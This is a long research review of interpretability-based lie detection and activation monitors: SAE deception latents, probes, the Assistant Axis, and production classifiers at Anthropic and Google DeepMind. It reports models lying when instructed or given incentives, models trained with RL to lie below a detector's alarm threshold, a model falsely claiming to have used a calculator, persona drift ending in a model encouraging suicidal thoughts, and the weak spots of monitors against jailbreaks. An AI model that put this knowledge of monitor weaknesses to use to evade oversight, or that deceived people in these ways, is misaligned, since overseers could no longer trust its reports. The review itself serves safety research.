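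Some models followed the instruction to lie much more than others. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 97% under the neutral prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 98% to 16%. But Llama 3.1 70B got 60% right under the deceptive prompt, and Mistral 7B got 92%, so it hardly lied. Long and colleagues examined the internals of only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

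They read the activations at the last token before the answer and trained separate probes for the truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts to predict what the model would answer. The probes worked about equally well for all three. At layer 15 of Llama, the better of two kinds of probe was 80% accurate for the truthful prompt, 85% for the neutral and 80% for the deceptive.

If a model reverses every answer, predicting its answer is the same as predicting the truth with the labels swapped. The result therefore suggests that the model still represents whether a statement is true while lying about it, as Mallen and colleagues' quirky models did on Bob's prompts. Detecting lies from missing activity would have to rely on something other than the model's representation of the truth, such as a feature that is active when the model answers truthfully.

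Long and colleagues looked for such features with SAEs. For each prompt, they averaged every latent over a whole set of statements, then compared the lists of active latents:

overlap = latents active under both prompts / latents active under either prompt

The overlap between the truthful and neutral prompts was above 0.80 in every layer of Llama. The overlap between the truthful and deceptive prompts dropped sharply between layers 10 and 16. The average readings under the truthful and deceptive prompts were furthest apart at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

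A drop in overlap doesn't show that any latents went silent. Suppose 100 latents are active under the truthful prompt. If all of them stay active under the deceptive prompt and 50 more activate, the overlap is 100/150, or 0.67. If 33 go silent and no others activate, the overlap is 67/100, also 0.67.

Single latents provide better evidence. In each layer, Long and colleagues picked the two latents whose average activation differed most between the truthful and deceptive prompts. On a varied collection of everyday claims, one of the two latents at layer 16 of Llama was active almost only under the truthful prompt. At layer 32, one was strongly active under the deceptive prompt but not under the truthful one. Long and colleagues suggest that features in the middle layers silence a "truth cue" and later ones amplify the deceptive answer.

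The layer-16 latent is the closest thing in this research to a truth feature that a lie switches off, but it is only a candidate. Long and colleagues did not test the effects of changing any features, and they report no AUROC for this latent. They also used a TopK SAE for Llama, so the latent may have switched off only because stronger latents displaced it.

### The lie or the instruction

A more serious problem is that every lie followed an instruction to lie. The truthful prompt contained the words "honest", "truthful" and "correctly", and the deceptive prompt contained "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". A latent that responded only to the instruction would have produced the same result. Such a latent would be useless in practice, since an operator can read the instruction directly.

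Correct answers given despite the deceptive prompt can show whether the "truth" latent tracks the lie or the instruction. Llama 8B gave such answers to about 10% of the simple statements and about 32% of the negated ones. If the latent were silent on those answers too, it would be tracking the instruction. Mistral 7B would be an even better test, because it received the same instruction and nearly always answered truthfully.

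The answer may be disappointing. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied latents that other methods would have called "reasoning features" because they were more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these latents became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. Long and colleagues selected their latents by the same kind of contrast.

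*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction problem directly, using probes on ordinary activations rather than SAE latents. The researchers had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer, and answer yes-or-no questions for which those beliefs imply the wrong answer. The models also answered these questions in their normal role as assistants. The researchers counted a character's answer as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model consistently gave as an assistant. This definition is broad because a model playing a character isn't clearly trying to deceive anyone.

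At first, each answer kept its own prompt, so a probe could separate lies from truths by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt, which removed that clue.

Another test checked whether the probe tracks truth or obedience. The model was asked for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The test compared the probe's scores for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

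| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Almost the same data, with a different training method | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
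| Honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe is an "honesty direction". A low score on it is the closest thing in the table to a loss of truth-related activity, but because the probe is linear, a low honesty score is equally a high dishonesty score. Its training resembles Long and colleagues' comparison in that only the instruction differed between the two groups. On the obedience test, the probe gave the false answer the higher honesty score about 93% of the time.

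If Long and colleagues' latent behaved like this probe, an alarm based on its silence would go off when a model refused an order to lie and told the truth. It would also miss lies that a model told obediently when the prompt didn't mention honesty.

The last row suggests a remedy. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions to the training set with prompts that instructed the model to answer incorrectly, and labelled each reply by whether it was factually correct. A correct reply to one of these questions disobeyed the prompt, so the probe had to learn to distinguish truth from obedience. A developer could choose truth latents in the same way, keeping only those that are active on correct answers whether or not the instructions ask for them.

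The researchers designed the new probe's training data with the obedience test in mind, so its perfect score on that test is unsurprising. Its score on the characters is better evidence. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Lies that nobody asked for

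The lies that matter most for safety are the ones a model tells without being instructed to lie. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared these with instructed lies in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt described a situation and a fact, and the user asked about the fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a second model judged whether it had. The study covered fabrication (inventing something false) and omission (leaving out something the user needs to know).

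For each kind of lie, Luikham computed the direction from the average activations on honest responses to the average on deceptive ones. The cosine similarity between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where 1 would mean the same direction and chance would give about 0.01. Instructed and spontaneous deception therefore look partly similar inside the model, but they also differ a lot.

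A probe trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed lies with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of only 0.918 on spontaneous lies, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. When a probe trained on instructed lies was also used to classify the type of deception, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

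Timing is another concern. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt. The signal appeared while the model was writing its response. Long and colleagues read their latents just before the response began, when an instruction to lie is already in the prompt but a spontaneous lie may be hard to detect. This may be less of a problem for their one-word answers than for Luikham's longer ones, since a one-word answer has to be determined by then. For longer answers, a monitor for missing truth features would probably have to read the latents throughout the response.

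Lies are harder still to detect in models that have learned to lie through training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did substantially worse on them, though the "Did you lie?" probe retained some signal. They also warn that mislabelling lies or failing to verify a model's beliefs can change the main results a lot. After training, a model may no longer believe the fact that researchers think it is lying about.

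No published study seems to have tested a detector that relies *only* on the loss of truth-related activity. Long and colleagues found a latent that such a detector might use, but they didn't build the detector. Other researchers' probes can use any change in the activations, so their AUROCs don't show how much of the signal comes from lost activity.

An instruction to lie can silence a feature that is active under an instruction to be truthful, but nobody has shown that lying itself does. A fair test, which nobody has run yet, would start with latents that are active on nearly all truthful answers to ordinary prompts. It would then measure how often they are silent on lies the model tells without being instructed to, and on honest answers that break an instruction.

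### Deception features in a game of hidden roles

There is more evidence on the second question, and most of it is discouraging. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted Secret Hitler, a game in which players belong to secret teams. They instruct the model to play ruthlessly to win and assign it the role of Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. They then give it an invented record of five rounds and part of a sixth, in which two players demand to know which party the model belongs to. Lying is against the rules, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon any offence. The model might win by lying, but would probably lose if it admitted its role.

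All 38 models lied at least once, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. The most capable models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, lied in every trial, while Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. Models also lied in versions without political parties, including one about snails and slugs. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that they can't conclude anything about spontaneous deception because the models were ordered to play ruthlessly.

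They then checked SAE latents in Gemma 2 whose automatic labels referred to deception. Four of these stayed silent in most of the lies, including "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech". Only one, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. An operator who treated silence in the other four as a sign that the model wasn't lying would have missed most of the lies.

The paper doesn't give the share of lies on which each latent was silent, or the share of honest answers on which it was active. An appendix also describes "deception and betrayal" and the political latent as "consistently flagged", but doesn't explain whether they were active or were only found by a keyword search. Some of the other examples were lies about insider trading from an earlier experiment with GPT-4. In those examples Gemma was reading another model's lie, so there was no particular reason to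 expect its own deception features to activate.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports much more regular activity. A feature labelled "Obscuring information" appeared in 95 of 100 cases, and one for secrets and confidentiality in 86. This fits with the game, where the one latent that responded was also about secrecy. However, a feature for "Negation and inability" appeared in 91 cases, so some of these features may reflect the wording of a denial. The counts don't show how often the same features would be active in honest answers.

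DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by changing features, a technique called steering. Using a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, they adjusted over 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, including some labelled as deception-related, between −1 (full suppression) and +1 (maximum activity). The model kept claiming to be a snail when it was a slug, even when they fully suppressed the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The tool worked for simpler concepts, since suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

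There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but also made the responses much less coherent. Maximising a latent for "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Maximising one for "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't. Changing latents related to identity often reduced the output to repeated fragments such as "I am".

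### Missing features or wrong labels

DeLeeuw and colleagues offer two explanations. The SAE may have failed to capture the mechanism behind strategic lying, perhaps because that mechanism is spread across many parts of the model. Or the SAE may have captured it, but the labels may be wrong.

Automatic labels can easily mislead because they describe the kind of text that activates a latent, and text that activates a "deception" latent is often *about* deception. A latent that responds to news stories about fraud has no obvious reason to activate when the model itself lies. The latent for "falsehoods in political speech" may be correctly labelled and still be useless as a lie detector.

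If the labels were the main problem, a classifier that ignored them should be able to find deception in the SAE's output. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes on the activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes on all 131,072 latents of an SAE for the same layer. They trained both on DolusChat, a collection of honest and deceptive answers, and tested them on four kinds of lie. They also trained an "upper-bound" probe on half of each test set. It used activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the response had been deceptive, so it shows how much information was available there. The table gives AUROCs, using logistic regression for the ordinary probes.

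| What the model lies about | Activations | SAE latents | Upper bound, activations | Upper bound, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, when told to convince the user | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a question with a harmful purpose | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

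The ordinary probes did badly with either input, so their similar results are weak evidence of what the SAE preserves. The upper-bound probes are more informative because they detected a clear signal for three of the four kinds of lie, and almost as much of it in the SAE latents as in the original activations. In this model, the SAE doesn't seem to lose much of the information a linear probe can use.

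Selecting latents by their labels seems to lose information about deception. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, picked 1,598 latents in Llama 3.1 8B whose descriptions matched words such as "lie" and "deceit", and trained a classifier on them. Its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for a classifier on the raw activations. The classifier on raw activations was still much better when both had only 300 labelled examples. So the selected latents together carry a fair amount of information about deception, but much less than the raw activations. This is compatible with most of these latents being silent on any particular lie.

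DeLeeuw and colleagues present a second experiment as evidence that unlabelled latents work better, but the evidence is weak. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to a Llama 70B model, and the average activity of its latents separated responses that made the trade from refusals. The latents that differed most, identified with an SAE for a smaller Llama, had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Securities market regulation". A response that carries out a trade naturally contains more about trading than a refusal does. The comparison also doesn't involve lying, since a model can trade illegally and be open about it.

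The failed steering is also inconclusive. Luikham steered deception in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model DeLeeuw and colleagues used, by adding or subtracting a direction computed from its activations. On prompts that gave the model an incentive to deceive, subtracting the instructed-deception direction lowered the judge's score for omission from 49.7 to 17.4 on a 100-point scale, and adding it raised the score to 75.5. The model therefore has internal activity that influences whether it deceives, and adjusting one labelled latent at a time may miss most of that activity.

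The choice of layers may also matter. Luikham changed layers 19 to 32, whereas Goodfire's published SAE for Llama 3.3 70B reads layer 50. If the steering tool used the same SAE, its changes may have come after the layers that determine what the model claims.

A feature can also be good for detecting deception but not for controlling it. Luikham's best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could hardly detect spontaneous deception. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence about whether a latent would work in a monitor.

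Unsuitable labels seem the better explanation for the silent latents, although SAEs do have gaps. Either way, the word "deception" in a latent's label gives an operator no reason to treat the latent's silence as evidence of honesty.

### Silence from a trained detector

A detector trained on real examples of lies is more trustworthy than a labelled latent, at least on lies like those in its training data. Cundy and Gleave's classifier on raw activations caught most lies in DolusChat with a false positive rate of only 0.1%. Catching more than 99% of them raised the false positive rate above 10%. At about that setting, the classifier's silence would lower the odds of a lie roughly ninetyfold, but it would flag one honest answer in ten. The SAE version had a lower AUROC, so it would presumably have to raise even more false alarms for its silence to be as reassuring.

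That reassurance doesn't apply to other kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on DolusChat examples using Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. When the model lied about whether it knew how to do something dangerous, the logistic probes had AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.13 at the two layers tested, and at the usual threshold they caught at most 1% of the lies. The lies usually got lower deception scores than the honest answers, so an operator who treated a low score as a sign of honesty would have been wrong most of the time.

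Treating low scores as suspicious would give an AUROC of 0.87 at the deeper layer, but this probably isn't an accidental absence signal. The lies in this test deny dangerous knowledge, so the probe may score them like ordinary, well-behaved refusals. The reversed rule would also fail when the model lies about its identity, where the same method gave AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.84 with high scores treated as suspicious.

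Training on more kinds of lie didn't solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and which type worked best depended on the test and the layer. At the deeper layer, training on fabrications was best for detecting lies about identity, while training on omissions was best for both tests with harmful requests. A mixture of all three was never the best. The study has no significance tests, so the exact ranking may not be reliable, but clearly no single type of lie prepared a probe to detect the others.

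A detector can also fall silent because training has taught the model to evade it. Cundy and Gleave simulated a developer who uses a lie detector to help label training data. Answers that the detector flagged went to careful reviewers, who penalised lies. The rest went to cheaper reviewers, who preferred a convincing lie to the truth. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting preferences.

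With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers it generates itself, the trained model's rate of lying depended heavily on the detector. It lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. In the second case, the detector was nearly silent because the model had learned to lie in ways that almost always scored below the alarm threshold. Many of these lies still scored higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them but also raised more false alarms. Models trained with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.

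Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the reinforcement learning with larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies after training fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. When the researchers trained the detector and the model on different datasets, keeping the detection rate high could raise false positives to impractical levels.

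## Monitors that act on a low reading, in research and in use

A monitor could check whether a model is still acting like its usual self, instead of trying to recognise lies. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but the models have also learned to imitate many other characters and sometimes slip into one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations that measures how closely a model resembles its usual character. They also built a system that intervenes when the reading gets too low.

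### Computing the axis

Lu and colleagues used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, with five prompts for each. The models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. A second model judged how fully each response played its role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the responses that did. They also recorded the models answering the questions as themselves. The axis is the difference between the two:

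axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across fully played roles

To get a reading for a new response, the researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the axis and add up the results. A high reading means the model resembles the Assistant.

The axis seems to be a natural direction for the models. Lu and colleagues found that it was close to the direction along which the roles differed most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. Evaluators and consultants were at one end of that main direction, and ghosts and bards were at the other. Gemma had almost the same main direction without chat training. The axis may therefore depend less than Macar and colleagues' gates do on the details of assistant training.

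Moving the activations along the axis also changed the models' behaviour. Pushing them towards the Assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful character. The models were more likely to replace their own identity with that of a role when the activations were pushed the other way. Qwen, told to act as an economist, normally explained that Alibaba had developed it, but after a push away from the Assistant end it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

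Because the axis is linear, a low Assistant reading is also a high role-play reading. *Many Are My Names*, a 2026 study of SAE features, suggests that the role-play description may sometimes be better. It found features that move a model between the Assistant and role-play along a similar axis. All but two of them had an average activation share below 1% when the model was acting as the Assistant. Such features are nearly inactive in normal use, so their inactivity couldn't serve as a warning.

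### How the reading falls during a conversation

To see when models leave their usual character, Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The readings stayed close to normal in conversations about coding or writing, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama. The reading sank as Llama began to claim a special relationship with the user, and Llama eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

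The reading depends mostly on what the user has just written. A statistical model given only the content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the reading high, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience lowered it. A monitor based on the axis could therefore appear to work while partly detecting the subject of the conversation.

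Still, the reading depends on more than the subject. In another conversation, the reading dropped when Qwen was prompted to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. It returned to normal when the user later asked several ordinary questions about research and investing. Qwen then refused half the time when asked about getting a fake passport, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

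Models' usual character may be less stable during coding than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found that drift also occurred in long coding sessions, where an agent can take hundreds of steps. Some models drifted almost immediately, others only after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing the earlier conversation didn't reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder of the assistant's role largely did. The drift mostly affected tone and how the models described themselves, so much of it may be harmless.

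### Raising a low reading to a minimum

Lu and colleagues call their remedy activation capping, although it sets a floor rather than a ceiling. At each chosen layer, it replaces the list of activations *h* using this rule:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the reading, and *τ* is the lowest reading allowed. If the reading is above *τ*, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the rule adds just enough of *v* to raise the reading to *τ*.

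Suppose a layer has two activations, the axis is (0.6, 0.8) and the floor is 5. If the activations are (1, 3), the reading is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, which is 2 below the floor. The rule adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8), giving (2.2, 4.6), and the new reading is 5. Activations of (5, 5) have a reading of 7, which is above the floor, so the rule does not change them.

The researchers chose the floor by testing the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the readings from 912,000 responses in the role-play experiment. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between preventing harmful answers and preserving the models' abilities.

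They add that the average Assistant response also has a reading near the 25th percentile. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the Assistant is at the far end of the axis, because most of the 912,000 responses came from role-play and should have had lower readings than the Assistant. Perhaps the researchers counted percentiles down from the Assistant end, in which case about three quarters of the responses would fall below the floor rather than one quarter.

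A floor near the Assistant's average would make a poor alarm threshold. If ordinary Assistant responses are spread evenly around their average, about half of them would trigger false alarms. This matters less for capping, because a response just below the floor needs only a tiny correction. An alarm would need a much lower threshold, based on the readings of ordinary responses rather than on a collection made up mostly of role-play.

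Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. They had to cap several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful responses between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would leave a harmful response rate of roughly 26% to 35%.

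The models' scores barely fell on four tests of ability, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised the scores slightly. However, the researchers chose the best setting using the same tests, so results on new prompts might be a little worse. None of the three models is a frontier model, and none used written reasoning in these experiments.

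### Low readings that mean no harm

When a user asks for a pirate story, they want the model to sound like a pirate, so a low reading is a sign that the model is doing what the user asked. Lu and colleagues don't report how often low readings are harmless, but one of their experiments gives some idea.

Researchers opened each conversation with Qwen and the other models by giving the model a role and an unrelated question. They recorded the reading, then asked a harmful question, and repeated this with 440 harmful questions for each of 2,750 openings. Lower readings went with more harmful answers. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 in magnitude, so the reading explained only about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often an opening led to harmful answers. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

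High readings were more informative, since they were very rarely followed by harmful answers. The axis is therefore more useful for identifying safe states than unsafe ones. Even the correlation probably overstates the danger of a low reading in normal use, because every conversation in the experiment went on to include a harmful request, while most people who ask for a pirate story never make a harmful request.

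A monitor could treat a low reading as suspicious only if nobody had asked the model to play a role. It would ignore the pirate but still catch the conversation in which Llama drifted by itself. It would miss the information broker, because the user had asked for that role.

It's also unclear whether capping makes harmless role-play duller, because the four tests included no creative writing. In one encouraging example, Qwen with capping still agreed to play the information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

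Lu and colleagues suggest that developers could track the reading while people use a model, to measure whether it is staying in character. They didn't build or test an alarm based on it.

### Anthropic's probe for dangerous requests

We found no documented monitor in use that relies on missing activity. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described activation monitors developed for their products, and these raise an alarm when a score linked to harm is high. Companies don't publish everything they run, so some may use an absence signal without documenting it publicly.

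Anthropic's system is designed to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check the text. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reduced both increases in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) by adding a linear probe that reads the model's own activations.

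The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the text. The system then decides whether to block the exchange by combining the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier.

The probe's training deliberately makes low scores unimportant. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, so training shouldn't penalise the probe for giving the opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, then weight the training error at each position *t* by

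weight = *e*^score(*t*) / sum of *e*^score over all positions

If three positions score 4, 0 and −4, their weights are about 98%, 2% and 0.03%. Training therefore concentrates on the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. This makes sense for detecting the presence of harm, but it means a low score at any one position is weak evidence about whether the whole exchange is safe.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live product. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. They don't report how many flags were correct, but even if all were mistakes, the false positive rate would be only about 0.05%.

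Paid testers tried to break the system with new attacks. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose work hadn't been used in training, only about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so it partly responds to dangerous subjects rather than dangerous intentions. But its mistakes tended to differ from those of the text classifiers, so combining it with a small text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. Similarly, two features provide more evidence when they don't go inactive at the same time.

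### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from activations in a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Long prompts were the main difficulty. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompt.

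| Type of prompt | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long harmless coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
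| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short attack barely changes the score of a long prompt. If 100 tokens score 5 each and 900,000 others score −1 each, the average is almost −1. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It worked on very long prompts even though the researchers had trained it only on short ones.

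Taking the highest reading can also cause more false alarms on longer prompts, because each additional token is another chance for one. One of the other probes, which added up the highest single-token readings from 20 detectors, flagged 82% of the very long harmless prompts.

A monitor for missing activity couldn't simply use the selected probe's solution. In a prompt of a million tokens, some passage would probably activate the expected feature, so the feature's highest reading would look normal even if it was inactive where it mattered. The monitor would need a way to identify where in the prompt the feature should be active.

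Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The system accepts prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty in these results was large.

This arrangement treats a low score as an all-clear, but the table shows that a low score is weaker evidence against some kinds of attack than others. A score below the selected probe's threshold reduces the odds that a request is a short, plain attack rather than an ordinary coding request by a factor of about 12. For an attack rewritten as a story, it reduces those odds by a factor of only about 2.3.

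The error rates come from tests, not live traffic. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but they give no error rates for those probes. They also warn that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Other ways to monitor a model in use

Anthropic also monitors for misuse without reading activations, by asking Claude to assess the safety of each conversation after it responds (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. The method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

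Activation monitors are also spreading to problems other than misuse. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect when an AI agent cheats to get a high score on a task. These probes, too, respond to the presence of an internal signal, in this case one that accompanies the cheating.

Tools that translate activations into text are more open-ended. Lindsey says one current priority of Anthropic's interpretability team is monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and these tools may suit that purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description. Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

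Such a description could in principle help someone notice a missing step, but they would have to know which step to expect, and they couldn't be sure the translator hadn't left it out.

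## Two case reports of a circuit that did not run

In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues looked for missing steps behind two of the model's responses. In one, the model falsely claimed to have used a calculator to find the cosine of 23423. In the other, it began to answer a harmful request and refused only after the first sentence. Like case reports in medicine, these examples show that something can happen, but not how often.

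### A number without a calculation

The model can't compute this cosine directly, and its attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so Lindsey and colleagues think it was guessing. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth.

We can tell without the graph that the claim about the calculator was false, but the graph helps us judge whether the model worked out the number in some other way.

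An empty graph means little unless the method can show a calculation when there is one. Lindsey and colleagues had a useful comparison, in which the model needed the square root of 0.64 and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. But the model may have memorised that 8 × 8 is 64, and recalling that fact could be much easier to detect than an attempt to approximate a cosine.

A third problem used the same cosine, but this time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. One step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed the model working backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then writing a value for the cosine that began with 0.8. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.

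Two tests support this account. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 moved the model's answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working consistently ended at the new one, but with the same change on the square-root problem, it always reached the correct answer. They report no such test for the calculator case, so the evidence that a backwards calculation happened is much stronger than the evidence that an ordinary one didn't.

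Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have done something their tool can't detect. For example, it might have favoured certain digits because cosines tend to be close to 1 or −1. About 29% of random angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, compared with 10% if all values were equally common. A model that had learned this could guess better than chance without calculating the cosine.

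Attribution graphs can also miss how a model does a calculation. A joint review by several research groups, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, discusses evidence that language models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs, and don't seem to recover the trigonometric method.

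Pruning can also remove a faint calculation. In *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that explains the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that their usual settings remove about 90% of a graph's nodes and 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

An empty graph is stronger evidence that the model guessed if the method detects most of the calculations that do take place. If guessing always leaves the graph empty and the method detects 90% of real calculations, an empty graph is ten times as likely when the model guessed as when it calculated. If the method detects only 25% of them, an empty graph is only 1.33 times as likely. Nobody has measured this detection rate. More generally, Lindsey and colleagues write that a failure to find problems would give only a "very modest update" against the idea that a model is dangerous.

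It would also be hard to build a monitor that detects this case. When the model adds numbers, many of its active features represent only that the text is mathematical or that a number should come next. The cosine question would presumably activate similar features, so a monitor that checked for mathematical activity in general would find nothing missing. It would need to check for features of the calculation itself, but this model may have no proper way of computing such a cosine, in which case there would be no such features to check for.

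### A refusal that came late

The second case is the harmful request that disguised a word, the name of a dangerous item that the user wanted to make.

When a user asked for the same thing directly, the model refused at once. Its features for the item, combined with the request to make something, activated features for the whole request. Those features then activated features for harmful requests, which led to the refusal.

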